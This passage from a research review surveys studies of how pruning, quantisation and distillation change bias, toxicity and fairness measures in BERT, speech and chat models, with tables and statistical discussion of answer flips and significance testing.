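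A lower stereotype score matters more if the model also treats people more fairly in use. Ramesh and colleagues tested this by training original and compressed models for practical tasks, including detecting toxic comments. They measured how often a model rates a harmless comment that mentions a demographic group as more toxic than a toxic comment that mentions none. BERT made this mistake in 6.6% of comparisons and DistilBERT in 10.8%. The rate rose from 5.3% in RoBERTa to 7.9% in DistilRoBERTa. Quantisation raised it by no more than 0.4 percentage points in BERT or RoBERTa.

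Another test used pairs of sentences with the same meaning, one in Standard American English and the other in African American English. The researchers counted the pairs in which a model judged one version positive and the other negative. The final column below counts only those in which the African American English version received the negative judgement:

| Model | Differing judgements | African American English judged negative |
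|---|---|---|
| BERT | 327 | 89 |
| 8-bit BERT | 374 | 93 |
| DistilBERT | 402 | 76 |
| BERT, 85% pruned | 487 | 147 |
| BERT, 90% pruned | 333 | 128 |
| RoBERTa | 343 | 102 |
| 8-bit RoBERTa | 322 | 115 |
| Larger BERT | 302 | 72 |
| 8-bit larger BERT | 331 | 156 |

Ramesh and colleagues measure bias by the total number of judgements that differ between dialects, which includes differences that favour African American English as well as those that disadvantage it. DistilBERT has a higher total than BERT, but fewer of its differences disadvantage African American English. In 8-bit RoBERTa, the total fell but the number of unfavourable differences rose.

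Stereotype scores can be poor predictors of how a model treats different dialects. Quantising the larger BERT moved its CrowS-Pairs scores closer to the unbiased score of 50, from an average of 11.2 points away to 6.2, but more than doubled the number of dialect pairs in which only the African American English version received a negative judgement.

The effects also differed by language. When the researchers quantised a multilingual BERT for hate-speech detection, its gender disparity rose from 0.043 to 0.080 in English and fell from 0.181 to 0.026 in Portuguese. They tested each model only once, so some of these changes may reflect chance in training. They conclude that compression can harm fairness, especially in English-only models, but that the effect depends on the model, method and test.

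Gee, Zugarini and Quadrianto (2023) found in *Are Compressed Language Models Less Subgroup Robust?* that performance on the worst-served group depended on both the compression method and the model's size. Compression did not always make results worse for minority groups.

### Speech models

*On the social bias of speech self-supervised models* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the reported benefits extend to audio. The researchers compressed three models that convert recordings into lists of numbers for tasks such as speech recognition. They measured bias with SpEAT, an audio version of SEAT that tests whether a model represents one group's voices as more similar than another's to speech with positive emotion. They compared women with men, younger speakers with older ones, and Americans with Koreans. The uncompressed Wav2Vec2 model had a gender effect size of 1.21 in favour of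 women, where anything above 0.8 counts as large.

The best results came from row pruning, a structured method that removes whole rows and columns of weights from some layers. In Wav2Vec2, it reduced all three effects. In a second model, MelHuBERT, it reduced the gender effect, but the age and nationality effects became negative, which means that the associations had reversed. They moved back towards zero as pruning continued. Other methods were less successful:

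| Method | Effect on bias |
|---|---|
| Row pruning | Generally lower for gender, age and nationality |
| Pruning of individual weights | Generally lower for age, mixed for gender and nationality |
| Pruning of attention heads, the parts that relate different moments in a recording | Lower for age, no clear change for gender or nationality |
| Distillation | Generally higher for gender and lower for age, mixed for nationality |

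Row pruning also made the models worse at recognising the individual sounds of speech. Wav2Vec2's error rate rose from 5.7% to 8.9% when half of the rows remained, and to 17.3% at the most extreme level of pruning. MelHuBERT's rose from 8.2% to 8.8% and then to 14.1%. Moderate row pruning of MelHuBERT is one of the more promising results for compression because it reduced accuracy only slightly.

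Small changes in effect size may be noise, because each group had only 55 to 60 recordings, which gives a single effect size a standard error of roughly 0.2. Row pruning to the most extreme level also took about half a million further training steps, and Lin and colleagues did not train an unpruned model for equally long. The extra steps are not an obvious explanation for the improvement, since they found that longer initial training tended to increase bias. They did not test whether a lower effect size led to more equal error rates for men and women.

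The shape of a network may affect bias more than its size does. Two small versions of Wav2Vec2 had almost the same number of weights, but the one with three wide layers had a gender effect of 0.07, while the one with 12 narrow layers had a gender effect of 0.85.

*Tiny, Always-on, and Fragile* (2023) compares performance for male and female speakers in keyword spotting, in which a small device listens for a few set words. When engineers prune such a model, their choice of what share of the weights to remove can lead to unequal performance for the two groups. So can their choice of learning rate, which controls how strongly training adjusts the weights. The paper also suggests low-effort ways to reduce the bias.

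## Quantised chat models: when two kinds of bias measure disagree

Chat models are language models trained further to follow instructions and answer questions. Researchers can test them for bias by computing the probabilities the models assign to prepared sentences, as in most of the work on BERT and Pythia, or by asking them questions and scoring the answers. Marcuzzi and colleagues did both with four chat models in a 2026 conference paper. Heavy quantisation tended to move the probability-based stereotype scores closer to 50, as Gonçalves and Strubell had found in older models, but the answers the models wrote often became more stereotypical.

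### Seven ways of quantising four models

Two of the models, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, are ordinary chat models with about 8 and 14 billion weights. The other two have the same designs and sizes but are reasoning models, which learned from the larger DeepSeek-R1 to reason at length before answering. The researchers applied AWQ at 3, 4 and 8 bits, GPTQ at 4 and 8 bits, and SmoothQuant with 4-bit or 8-bit weights and 8-bit activations (W4A8 and W8A8).

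They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Their stereotype tests included StereoSet, BBQ and RedditBias, a set of sentence pairs that differ only in the group they mention. One pair makes the same remark about a mother who is a nurse and a father who is a nurse. To find out which sentence a model prefers, the researchers compared perplexities:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of the sentence's word-pieces)

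Perplexity is lower for text that the model considers more probable, so the sentence with the lower perplexity counts as the preferred one.

Marcuzzi and colleagues ran each bias test once, with the models always choosing the most probable next word-piece. To judge whether a difference between the original and quantised models was significant, they randomly swapped the two models' outputs 10,000 times and counted how often the resulting difference was at least as large as the real one.

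### LLaMA at 8, 4 and 3 bits

The table follows the ordinary LLaMA model as AWQ stores its weights with fewer bits. An asterisk marks a significant difference from the original.

| Measure | Original | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 63.1 | 62.0 | 64.8* | 42.6* |
| RedditBias stereotype score (ideal 50) | 73.4 | 73.3 | 72.9 | 66.7* |
| StereoSet stereotype score (ideal 50) | 67.6 | 67.1 | 66.4 | 65.7 |
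| BBQ bias, ambiguous questions (ideal 0) | 3.8 | 5.7* | 7.0* | 13.0* |
| BOLD toxicity | 88.9 | 88.2 | 76.6* | 52.4* |

The 3-bit model scores as less biased than the original on RedditBias but more than three times as biased on BBQ. Its accuracy on MMLU is also about a third lower.

The BBQ score here is the percentage of usable answers that are stereotypical minus the percentage that are anti-stereotypical, which is equivalent to Parrish and colleagues' score for ambiguous questions. A model that guessed at random would score about zero, so guessing alone cannot explain the rise to 13.0. But the score can also rise because the model names a group more often, even if the share of those answers that follow the stereotype stays the same. If the original names a group in 10% of its answers and 69% of those follow the stereotype, it scores 3.8. If the quantised model names a group in 34% of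 its answers and the share following the stereotype is still 69%, it scores about 13. Users would see more stereotypical answers either way, but the cause might be that the model is worse at detecting when a question gives too little information to answer, rather than a stronger preference for stereotypes.

Missing answers also complicate the comparison. The 3-bit model gave no usable answer to 21.9% of the BBQ questions, compared with 1.6% for the original model, and the score excludes these cases. If missing answers were equally common among ambiguous and disambiguated questions, counting them all as unbiased would lower the 3-bit score to about 10, which is still well above the original model's score.

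The 4-bit model gives clearer evidence. Its BBQ score nearly doubled, even though it did slightly better than the original on MMLU and left few BBQ questions unanswered, so a general loss of ability cannot explain the whole increase. Its RedditBias score hardly changed.

Across all four models and seven settings, the BBQ score rose significantly in 11 cases, six of them in LLaMA. Qwen, by contrast, scored 2.2 both before and after 3-bit AWQ. The only significant fall was in LLaMA under W4A8, which lowered the BBQ score from 3.8 to 2.3 and also lowered the RedditBias score, to 65.7. The two kinds of measure therefore agreed in that case, but the model had lost 15.6 points on MMLU.

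On WinoBias, where a model must work out which of two people a pronoun refers to, quantisation tended to widen the accuracy gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. In an example Marcuzzi and colleagues describe in detail, an attendant reminds a driver to pick up the boss, and "her" refers to the driver. The 3-bit version of the Qwen-based reasoning model assumed that "her" must mean the attendant and based the rest of its reasoning on that mistake. The example illustrates how a stereotype can affect an answer, but one selected case cannot show how often this happens.

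### Why stereotype scores drift towards 50

To explain the conflicting results, Marcuzzi and colleagues examined the average log-likelihood that each model assigned to stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. Log-likelihood is the logarithm of a sentence's probability, so a lower value means a lower probability. As quantisation became more aggressive, the averages fell by similar amounts for both types of sentence. They concluded that the models had become more uncertain about both types, not less biased.

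An equal fall in every pair would leave the stereotype score unchanged, however, because the score depends only on which sentence is more probable. For each pair, let

D = average log-probability of the stereotypical sentence − average log-probability of the other

where each average is taken over the sentence's word-pieces. The pair counts as stereotypical when D is above zero. If the two averages are −3.0 and −3.2, D is 0.2. If both fall by 0.6, D is still 0.2 and the model still prefers the stereotype. Only an unequal change, such as to −3.7 and −3.6, can reverse the preference.

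Random rounding errors could produce such unequal changes. If the values of D follow a bell curve, a score of 73.4 means their average is about 0.62 standard deviations above zero. If quantisation then adds random errors with the same standard deviation as the original values, the score falls to about 67, close to the 66.7 measured for 3-bit LLaMA. In this case the average preference for stereotypes stays the same, but the random errors reverse some of the individual preferences.

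A real reduction in bias could produce the same score. If there were no random errors but the average preference shrank by about 30%, the score would again be close to 67. However, the two average log-likelihoods fell by similar amounts, which favours random errors as the explanation, since a real reduction would bring the averages closer together.

Another of the paper's results fits less well. Marcuzzi and colleagues calculated an effect size, the average difference between the two types of sentence divided by its standard deviation. Under heavy quantisation, some effect sizes became negative, meaning the models preferred the anti-stereotypical sentences on average. Random errors can push an effect size towards zero but would not normally push it past zero unless a few extreme sentences dominated the average.

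Increased uncertainty is therefore a plausible explanation for much of the drift, but Marcuzzi and colleagues say they have not established a causal mechanism. They extend the explanation to the lower StereoSet scores that Gonçalves and Strubell reported, although they did not measure log-likelihoods in those older models. The explanation is consistent with DistilBERT, whose low stereotype score came with a severe loss of language ability.

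The drift is also uneven. On RedditBias, five of the 28 quantised models moved significantly closer to 50 and none moved significantly further away. The largest change was 10.5 points, in the LLaMA-based reasoning model at 3 bits, although the paper's text gives the reductions as no more than 5%. On StereoSet, only two of the 28 changes were significant.

### Decisions about men and women

DiscrimEval asks about each person separately, so a model can approve everyone. *The Impact of Inference Acceleration on Bias of LLMs* (Kirsten, Habernal and colleagues, 2024) introduced a variant, DiscrimEvalGen, in which only one of several people can receive the benefit. For example, the model might have to choose whether a man, a woman or a non-binary person gets a backstage pass. Marcuzzi and colleagues added the option "Prefer not to answer" and a second set of questions about race, bringing the total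 to 140.

In all four models, stronger quantisation made this neutral choice less common and widened the gap between the groups chosen most and least often. But the share of unusable answers rose from 21.4% to 52.9% for LLaMA at 3 bits, and reached 91.4% for the LLaMA-based reasoning model under W4A8, leaving only about 12 answers to analyse.

Another test, DT-Fairness, describes 200 people and asks whether each earns more than a certain amount. The demographic parity difference is the absolute difference between the shares of men and women for whom the model predicts a high income. The table gives it in percentage points, with asterisks again marking significant changes:

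| Setting | LLaMA | Qwen | LLaMA-based reasoning model | Qwen-based reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| AWQ, 3 bits | 9.9* | 8.0* | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 0.4* | 1.0 | 6.0* | 0.4 |
| AWQ, 8 bits | 0.6* | 7.0* | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 0.2* | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| GPTQ, 8 bits | 13.8* | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| SmoothQuant, W4A8 | 6.9 | 2.6 | 8.2* | 1.0 |
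| SmoothQuant, W8A8 | 5.4 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 |

Marcuzzi and colleagues conclude that quantisation harms fairness. Six of the nine significant changes in disparity are increases, but the other three are large decreases in LLaMA. Disparity does not rise or fall steadily with precision. Quantising LLaMA to 8 bits almost eliminated the disparity with AWQ and more than doubled it with GPTQ, even though 8-bit quantisation had little effect on the model's general ability, RedditBias score or toxicity.

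The test included so few people that a handful of decisions can produce changes of this size. Demographic parity also doesn't measure whether the predictions are correct. A second measure, the equalised odds difference, compares the two groups' error rates. Under 8-bit AWQ, LLaMA's equalised odds difference rose slightly, from 8.3 to 9.5, while its demographic parity difference fell from 6.1 to 0.6.

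Results on the probability-based version of DiscrimEval mostly changed little. For LLaMA at 3 bits, the average gap between groups in the probability of "yes" fell from 2.0 to 0.9 percentage points, so bias again appeared to fall by this measure while the written income predictions became more unequal. The main exception to the small changes was Qwen under W4A8, where the probability gap rose from 2.2 to 10.4 points.

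### Earlier reports of fairer quantised models

*Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024), an influential study, reported that moderate quantisation could improve fairness. It compressed three models with 13 billion weights each and scored them from 0 to 100 on eight aspects of trustworthiness. At 8 bits, scores fell by less than three points. At 4 bits, the fairness score of the chat model LLaMA-2 rose by more than five points with GPTQ, one of the two quantisation methods tested. At 3 bits, the fairness score fell by about ten points even with the better method, AWQ.

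Their fairness test also had models predict income, and it counted a refusal as a prediction of low income. A model that refuses to answer about most men and most women therefore appears fair. This is how the 8-bit model improved, as it refused more than 50% of the time. Hong and colleagues point out that such a model is fair but useless for the task.

The improvement at 4 bits is harder to dismiss, because the refusal rate did not rise. When the prompt included 16 worked examples, quantisation reduced the equalised odds difference by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without examples, which is how Marcuzzi and colleagues ran the test, quantisation had little effect. Hong and colleagues add that improvements often appeared where the original model had performed badly.

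They also repeated the 3-bit and 4-bit quantisation with three random samples of calibration data. With 4-bit GPTQ, the choice of sample could shift the fairness score by more than five points, about as much as the reported improvement. Marcuzzi and colleagues did not repeat their quantisation with different samples, so some of the erratic results for demographic parity may depend on the sample they used.

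Newer benchmarks show no steady relationship either. In *Enhancing Trustworthiness with Mixed Precision* (2025), models quantised with GPTQ scored high on fairness at 8 and 3 bits but lower at 4. With AWQ, fairness dropped only at 3 bits. That paper rates AWQ as more robust for trustworthiness overall, but *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026) rates GPTQ higher. A developer therefore cannot use a general ranking to choose a fair quantisation method.

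### Toxic text on request

LLaMA's toxicity on BOLD, a set of sentence openings from Wikipedia, fell from 88.9% to 52.4% when the model was quantised to 3 bits. Both figures are high because Marcuzzi and colleagues told the models to continue the sentences with toxic text. The test therefore measures how fully a model complies with a harmful request, not how often it would insult people unprompted.

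The researchers had another language model remove continuations that did not follow the instructions. This filter kept 98.5% of the original LLaMA's continuations and 75.9% of the 3-bit version's. On a second toxicity test, it kept 82.0% and 8.0% respectively. Quantisation also shortened LLaMA's text on BOLD from an average of 220 word-pieces to 120, which might explain part of the fall in toxicity, as with distilled GPT-2. But even when limited to 50, 100 or 150 word-pieces, the original models produced more toxic text than quantised models did at similar lengths.

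Hong and colleagues observed the opposite effect when they used GPTQ to compress LLaMA-2 to 3 bits. The model became far more toxic, and its score on that test fell by about 50 points. But they had instructed the model not to write toxic content. The 3-bit version responded to about 80% of the toxic prompts, compared with 10% to 60% for less compressed versions. They suspect that quantisation damaged the model's ability to follow instructions, and a separate test of that ability supported this. The same kind of damage could explain why LLaMA's output was less toxic when Marcuzzi and colleagues asked for toxic text.

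Marcuzzi and colleagues found that differences in toxicity between demographic groups usually changed little. LLaMA at 3 bits was again an exception. Its average difference between groups on BOLD rose from 4.3 to 12.3 points while its overall toxicity fell.

### Groups and dialects

Marcuzzi and colleagues also analysed demographic groups separately. In most tests, quantisation had similar effects on the groups within each category. The gap in WinoBias accuracy between male and female pronouns generally changed by less than three points. On DiscrimEval, they counted how often each group received the highest probability of "yes", and found noticeable shifts only with 3-bit AWQ and W4A8.

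There were exceptions. On BBQ, bias about religion rose significantly in the reasoning models, and bias about both gender and religion rose in the ordinary chat models. On WinoBias, the LLaMA-based reasoning model became more stereotypical about men and less so about women, and these changes partly cancel out in a combined score.

Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Perplexity*, had found larger differences between categories. They tested LLaMA-2 and its instruction-trained variant Tülu-2, each in two sizes. Quantising the larger LLaMA-2 to 8 bits raised its BBQ age bias by 9.4 points and lowered its bias for combinations of race and gender by 1.2. With 4-bit AWQ, the changes were +10.6 and −1.5. Marcuzzi and colleagues suggest that their results are more consistent because they used the same demographic categories throughout. But those categories were gender, race and religion, so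 their study cannot confirm or contradict the large increase for age.

Xu and colleagues also compared perplexity on tweets in African American English with tweets in White-aligned English, and on African American English literature with a general collection of books. The original LLaMA-2 models had higher perplexity on the African American English texts. Pruning and quantisation raised perplexity for both dialects without narrowing the gap.

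The gap was large compared with the effect of compression. LLaMA-2 with half its weights removed still had lower perplexity on standard English than the complete model had on African American English. Xu and colleagues argue that a speaker of White-aligned English could get better service from a model half the size, at half the cost. The two collections of books also differ in subject and style, so that comparison is imperfect. The tweets are more closely matched, but perplexity alone does not measure how well a model answers questions in either dialect.

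### Pruned models with low bias scores

In the same study, pruning lowered toxicity partly by destroying the models' ability to write. The simplest method, which removes the smallest weights, cut toxicity almost to zero because the output was no longer language. As the other pruning methods removed more weights, bias on the disambiguated BBQ questions increased, even though the models' text scored as more respectful. Quantisation to 8 or 4 bits largely preserved both the models' abilities and their overall bias.

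Kirsten and colleagues found some of the best results for pruning. They compressed three chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights, using several kinds of quantisation and two forms of Wanda, a pruning method that removes weights that are small or that multiply small activations. The unstructured form removes half of the weights, wherever they lie. The structured form keeps at most two of every four neighbouring weights, a pattern that some graphics processors can process faster.

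The table shows three of their six measures. Agreement is the percentage of stereotypical statements that a model endorsed after the researchers told it to disregard its content policy. The decision gap, measured on DiscrimEval, is the difference between the highest and lowest probability of "yes" among 135 profiles, averaged over the scenarios.

| Measure and model | Original | Structured pruning | Unstructured pruning | 4-bit AWQ |
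|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs score, LLaMA-2 | 65 | 60 | 63 | 64 |
| CrowS-Pairs score, Mistral | 68 | 66 | 68 | 67 |
| CrowS-Pairs score, LLaMA-3.1 | 66 | 63 | 65 | 66 |
| Agreement, LLaMA-2 | 22 | 22 | 9 | 18 |
| Agreement, Mistral | 21 | 6 | 98 | 94 |
| Agreement, LLaMA-3.1 | 10 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Decision gap, LLaMA-2 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| Decision gap, Mistral | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
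| Decision gap, LLaMA-3.1 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.21 |

AWQ lowered Mistral's CrowS-Pairs score by one point but raised its agreement with stereotypes from 21% to 94%. In LLaMA-3.1, AWQ left the CrowS-Pairs score unchanged but reduced agreement to zero. The CrowS-Pairs score, which is based on probabilities, therefore did not reflect large changes in either direction. Probability-based measures can be sensitive to compression, though, since the decision gap is also based on probabilities and changed a great deal.

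Structured pruning lowered every score in the table or left it unchanged. But the pruned models sometimes failed to follow instructions or produced repetitive nonsense. In LLaMA-3.1's output, the share of words not found in a dictionary rose from 11% to 25%. Such damage could shrink the decision gap even if the model's preferences stayed the same. For example, if the probabilities of "yes" range from 0.60 to 0.80 and a damaged model shifts half of each to irrelevant words, they will range from 0.30 to 0.40, and the gap will fall from 0.20 to 0.10.

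Other tests also show that structured pruning does not generally remove bias. On DiscrimEvalGen, when answers were sampled from the model's probabilities, pruning reduced Mistral's gender disparity from 0.82 to 0.17 but increased LLaMA-3.1's from 0.16 to 0.52. It also made all three models less accurate at recalling facts about different countries. Kirsten and colleagues say such reductions in bias are often incidental and recommend testing each compressed model separately.

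The 2025 workshop paper *Does Compression Exacerbate Large Language Models' Social Bias?* also found that the effects depend on the model. It applied pruning, quantisation and distillation to Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral models, then compared perplexities for prompts that differed only in which of about 600 identity descriptions they used. Compression seemed to strengthen stereotypes in some cases and had little effect in others. Because the test relies on perplexity, it could have missed changes in written answers like those in Mistral.

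In *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) measured how often three models gave stereotypical answers to 12,148 ambiguous BBQ questions. Removing half of Mistral's weights with unstructured Wanda pruning raised its perplexity on ordinary text by only 3.5%, but raised its share of stereotypical answers from 28.2% to 51.9%. Random guessing among the three answer options would give about 33%. The same amount of pruning hardly changed the share in the other two models, Gemma and Phi.

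At 70% pruning, Gemma's share of stereotypical answers rose from 6.5% to 33.2%, which the paper counts as a fivefold amplification of bias. But 33.7% of its answers were "unknown", which leaves 33.1% anti-stereotypical, so the three shares were nearly equal, as they would be if the model were guessing. On the BBQ score that Marcuzzi and colleagues use, Gemma's bias would have fallen from about 6 to almost zero. Mistral's BBQ score, by contrast, must have risen at 50% pruning, from about 17 to at least 30. Its "unknown" share fell steadily with pruning and was still 26.5% at 70%, so anti-stereotypical answers can have made up at most 21.6% at 50%.

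## Fifty quantised models compared answer by answer

Hua and colleagues counted flips in 50 quantised chat models to look for changes that overall bias scores can hide. They found many flips, but rises in bias were about as common as falls, and most bias scores did not change significantly. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, reported a clearer shift towards stereotypes in three models at 3 bits, but their figures imply that anti-stereotypical answers increased by almost the same amount.

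### Matching answers before and after

Hua and colleagues used ten models from the LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. They quantised each model in five ways: to 8 bits with round-to-nearest, and to 4 bits with round-to-nearest, GPTQ, AWQ, or SmoothQuant followed by round-to-nearest. The activations stayed at 16 bits. The ten originals and 50 quantised versions each answered about 85,800 questions, which produced 5.1 million answers.

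The questions came from 13 datasets. Nine offer fixed options, and these include StereoSet, the ambiguous half of BBQ, tests of whether a model recognises toxic comments, and predictions of income or loan default. The researchers counted the option with the highest average probability as the model's answer, so no question dropped out of the comparison. In the other four, the model writes freely, for example by continuing a prejudiced passage, and an automatic judge labels the text safe or unsafe.

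Like Marcuzzi and colleagues, Hua and colleagues tested whether a bias score had changed by randomly swapping the two models' answers. This permutation test works because, if quantisation makes no difference, it doesn't matter which answer in a pair is labelled "original" and which "quantised". They ran 1,000 rounds of swaps, also resampling the questions to account for the dataset's particular selection. Because they tested so many scores, they also applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false alarms to 5% of the results declared significant.

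### Flips and net changes

Suppose a model gives 300 biased answers to 1,000 questions. If 100 answers flip each way after quantisation, the score is still 30%.

Now suppose that 60 answers become biased and 40 become unbiased, so the score rises to 32%. McNemar's test, a method from 1947 for before-and-after comparisons, judges this change from the 100 flipped answers alone. If quantisation has no overall tendency, each flip is like a coin toss. The test statistic, which is the square of the z used above for BERT's religion score, is

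(60 − 40)² ÷ (60 + 40) = 4

Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level, so this change is barely significant, with a p-value of 0.046. An exact calculation based on coin-toss probabilities gives 0.057, slightly above the 5% threshold, so 60 against 40 is a borderline case.

Pairing makes the comparison more sensitive. If the 30% and 32% came from two separate sets of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.1 percentage points, and a two-point rise would look like noise. With paired answers and 100 flips, the standard error is one point. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend McNemar's test for this reason when engineers check whether compression has lowered a model's accuracy.

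Their results also show that the number of flips is a poor measure of harm. Running the same uncompressed Llama model a second time flipped 1.3% of its scores between right and wrong, and changing the hardware or software flipped up to 2.8%, because of tiny numerical differences in the calculations. Two 8-bit quantisation methods flipped similar shares, 8.7% and 9.0%, but only the second significantly reduced accuracy, by 0.8 points.

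### Changes in the bias scores

Hua and colleagues found that 17.8% of the bias scores changed significantly after quantisation, or 11.4% after correction for multiple tests. Chance alone would produce about 5% before correction, so quantisation affected some scores. But the significant changes centred on zero, showing no overall shift towards more or less bias. Up to 21% of answers flipped between biased and unbiased even when the score did not change significantly.

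The effect depended on the test. Up to 41% of scores changed on the most sensitive dataset, BiasLens-Choices, in which the model plays a member of a social group and either picks one of two prejudiced answers or declines to answer. Scores on StereoSet, BBQ and the income and loan predictions hardly changed. The number of bits mattered too:

| Quantisation method | Bias scores that changed significantly |
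|---|---|
| Round-to-nearest, 8 bits | 2% |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 9% |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 11% |
| Round-to-nearest, 4 bits | 12% |
| SmoothQuant and round-to-nearest, 4 bits | 13% |

Hua and colleagues therefore advise developers to use 8 bits rather than 4 where possible. However, they tested only one 8-bit method, and 8-bit versions are not always safe. Marcuzzi and colleagues found that 8-bit AWQ significantly raised LLaMA's BBQ score.

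Larger models were not consistently more stable. Quantisation changed 2% of the scores for Qwen 2 with 7 billion weights, compared with 7% for LLaMA 3.1 and 9% for Ministral, which both have 8 billion. Among the five sizes of Qwen 2.5, changes became more common with size on some datasets and less common on others. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024), which proposed counting flips as a check on compressed language models, had found that larger models usually flipped less. But it tested models of up to 70 billion weights on questions with factual or common-sense answers. A larger model may recall more facts without being more confident in its answer to an ambiguous question about two strangers.

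Quantisation can also change which model looks least biased. In a test of multi-turn conversations, 4-bit rounding moved Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion weights from fifth place to first, and the smallest LLaMA model from second to fourth. A developer who chooses between models by their bias scores should therefore compare the versions users will get.

### Why uncertain answers flip

The best predictor of a flip was the original model's uncertainty. Hua and colleagues measured it with normalised entropy:

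uncertainty = −Σ p log p ÷ log K

Here K is the number of options and p is each option's probability. The uncertainty is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when all options are equally likely. With three options, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give an uncertainty of 0.10, while 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 give 0.78. A small rounding error could easily reverse the order of the top two options in the second case but not in the first.

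The table shows the percentage of answers that changed. High uncertainty means above 0.66, and low means 0.33 or less.

| Dataset | Share of answers with high uncertainty | Changed, high uncertainty | Changed, medium | Changed, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 22% | 21% | 12% | 6% |
| BiasLens-Choices | 29% | 18% | 6% | 0% |
| StereoSet | 84% | 11% | 2% | 1% |
| Loan default | 62% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
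| Toxic comments | 78% | 10% | 2% | 0% |

On another dataset, about people with stigmatised conditions, the models were almost certain of every answer, and fewer than 1% changed.

On BBQ, the models gave almost no probability to the "unknown" option, which left a choice between two groups of people. A perfect tie between two of three options has an uncertainty of log 2 ÷ log 3, or 0.63, just below the cut-off for "high". Many of the medium-uncertainty answers were therefore near-ties, which helps explain why 12% of the answers in that category changed.

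Near-ties also help explain why the flips largely cancel out. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) examined models' choices of the next word-piece when the two leading candidates were close. Compression narrowed the leader's advantage about as often as it widened it. Across 372 compressed or otherwise altered models, the median share of narrowed leads was 50.4%. If similar numbers of biased and unbiased answers are close to a tie, small errors like these will flip similar numbers in each direction.

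Larger errors can also flip answers that were further from the tie. A model with 900 unbiased answers and 100 biased ones has many more unbiased answers that could flip, so heavy compression could increase the number of biased answers even if the errors were no more likely to push towards bias than away from it.

To test whether uncertainty causes flips, Hua and colleagues changed the uncertainty of the smallest Qwen 2.5 model before quantising it. They used 5,322 BBQ questions about groups for which answers had flipped especially often or rarely, half for training and half for testing. They trained one version to prefer "unknown" to the stereotypical answer, which made it more certain, and another to treat those two answers as equally likely, which made it less certain. After 4-bit rounding, answers flipped more often the more the training had raised their uncertainty. This supports a causal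 link, although the researchers acknowledge that the training may have changed other properties of the model. The result also comes from a single small model.

### Short people, men and women

For each group in BBQ, Hua and colleagues subtracted the percentage of answers that became unbiased from the percentage that became biased. Across all the quantised models, the result was −1.1 points for short people and +1.6 for men. The largest changes they highlight in individual models are −14.1 points for short people and +18.6 for men, which they describe as a range of about 33 points within the same model.

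The two extremes come from different models. The fall for short people occurred in the largest Qwen 2.5 model, quantised with GPTQ, and the rise for men occurred in the smallest, quantised with round-to-nearest. Averaged over the quantised versions of the largest model, the changes still spanned 21 points, from −10.3 for short people to +11.0 for Nigerian people.

Biased answers became much more common for both men and women in this model. The figure for women was +17.0, and the confidence intervals for the two groups overlap, so the rise for men does not show that quantisation was worse for men than for women.

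The researchers also found these extremes by searching through many groups in 50 quantised models, and such a search will turn up some large changes by chance, especially for groups with few questions. BBQ has only 64 questions about short people, so a fall of 14.1 points is a net change of nine answers. Another listed extreme is a fall of 18.8 points for pansexual people in a small LLaMA model. Eight of the 32 answers flipped, seven towards unbiased and one towards biased. An exact McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.07 even before allowing for the search.

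The rise for men is much better supported. It is based on 732 questions, and the reported percentages imply that about 211 answers became biased and 75 became unbiased. Chance is very unlikely to produce such an imbalance, even across many comparisons. The confidence interval of 15 to 22 points understates the uncertainty, because BBQ generates many similar questions from each template and their answers may change together.

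### Mistakes by the automatic judge

In the four datasets with written answers, the judge was LLaMA Guard 3, a model that detects harmful text. To check it, a graduate student labelled 400 answers from three of these datasets without seeing its decisions. The judge was right 88% of the time when it found no change between the original and quantised answers, and 64% of the time when it found a flip.

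The second figure was 85% to 90% for conversational replies, 55% for answers justifying a prejudiced claim, and 40% to 50% for continuations of prejudiced passages. Each figure rests on only about 20 reported flips. Hua and colleagues therefore treat the flip rates on the weaker datasets as upper limits, and the true rates may be about half as high. The multiple-choice results do not depend on the judge.

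### From 16 bits to 3

In a separate experiment from the pruning one above, Rath and Maliakkal asked three models 12,148 ambiguous BBQ questions at five levels of precision. Each model answered every question with a single letter, five times at each level, with a little randomness in the choice of answer, giving 911,100 answers in total.

The researchers first identified the questions on which the original model never gave the stereotypical answer in its five attempts. They then counted how many of these received at least one stereotypical answer after quantisation:

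| Model | Questions with no stereotypical answers at 16 bits | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 10,393 | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 8,642 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11,176 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% |

Randomness could produce one stereotypical answer in five attempts, but it cannot explain most of the changes at 3 bits. Of Phi's answers to previously unbiased questions, 19.5% were stereotypical. These all came from the 21.1% of questions that changed, so those questions must have received stereotypical answers about 92% of the time.

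Most of the damage occurred between 4 and 3 bits. Rath and Maliakkal emphasise that perplexity, a common check on compressed models, is a poor warning sign of this damage, especially for Mistral. Mistral's perplexity rose by only 2.8% at 4 bits and 10.2% at 3 bits. Phi's rose by 10.5% at 4 bits and 83.3% at 3 bits, so an engineer would have noticed a problem with the 3-bit version.

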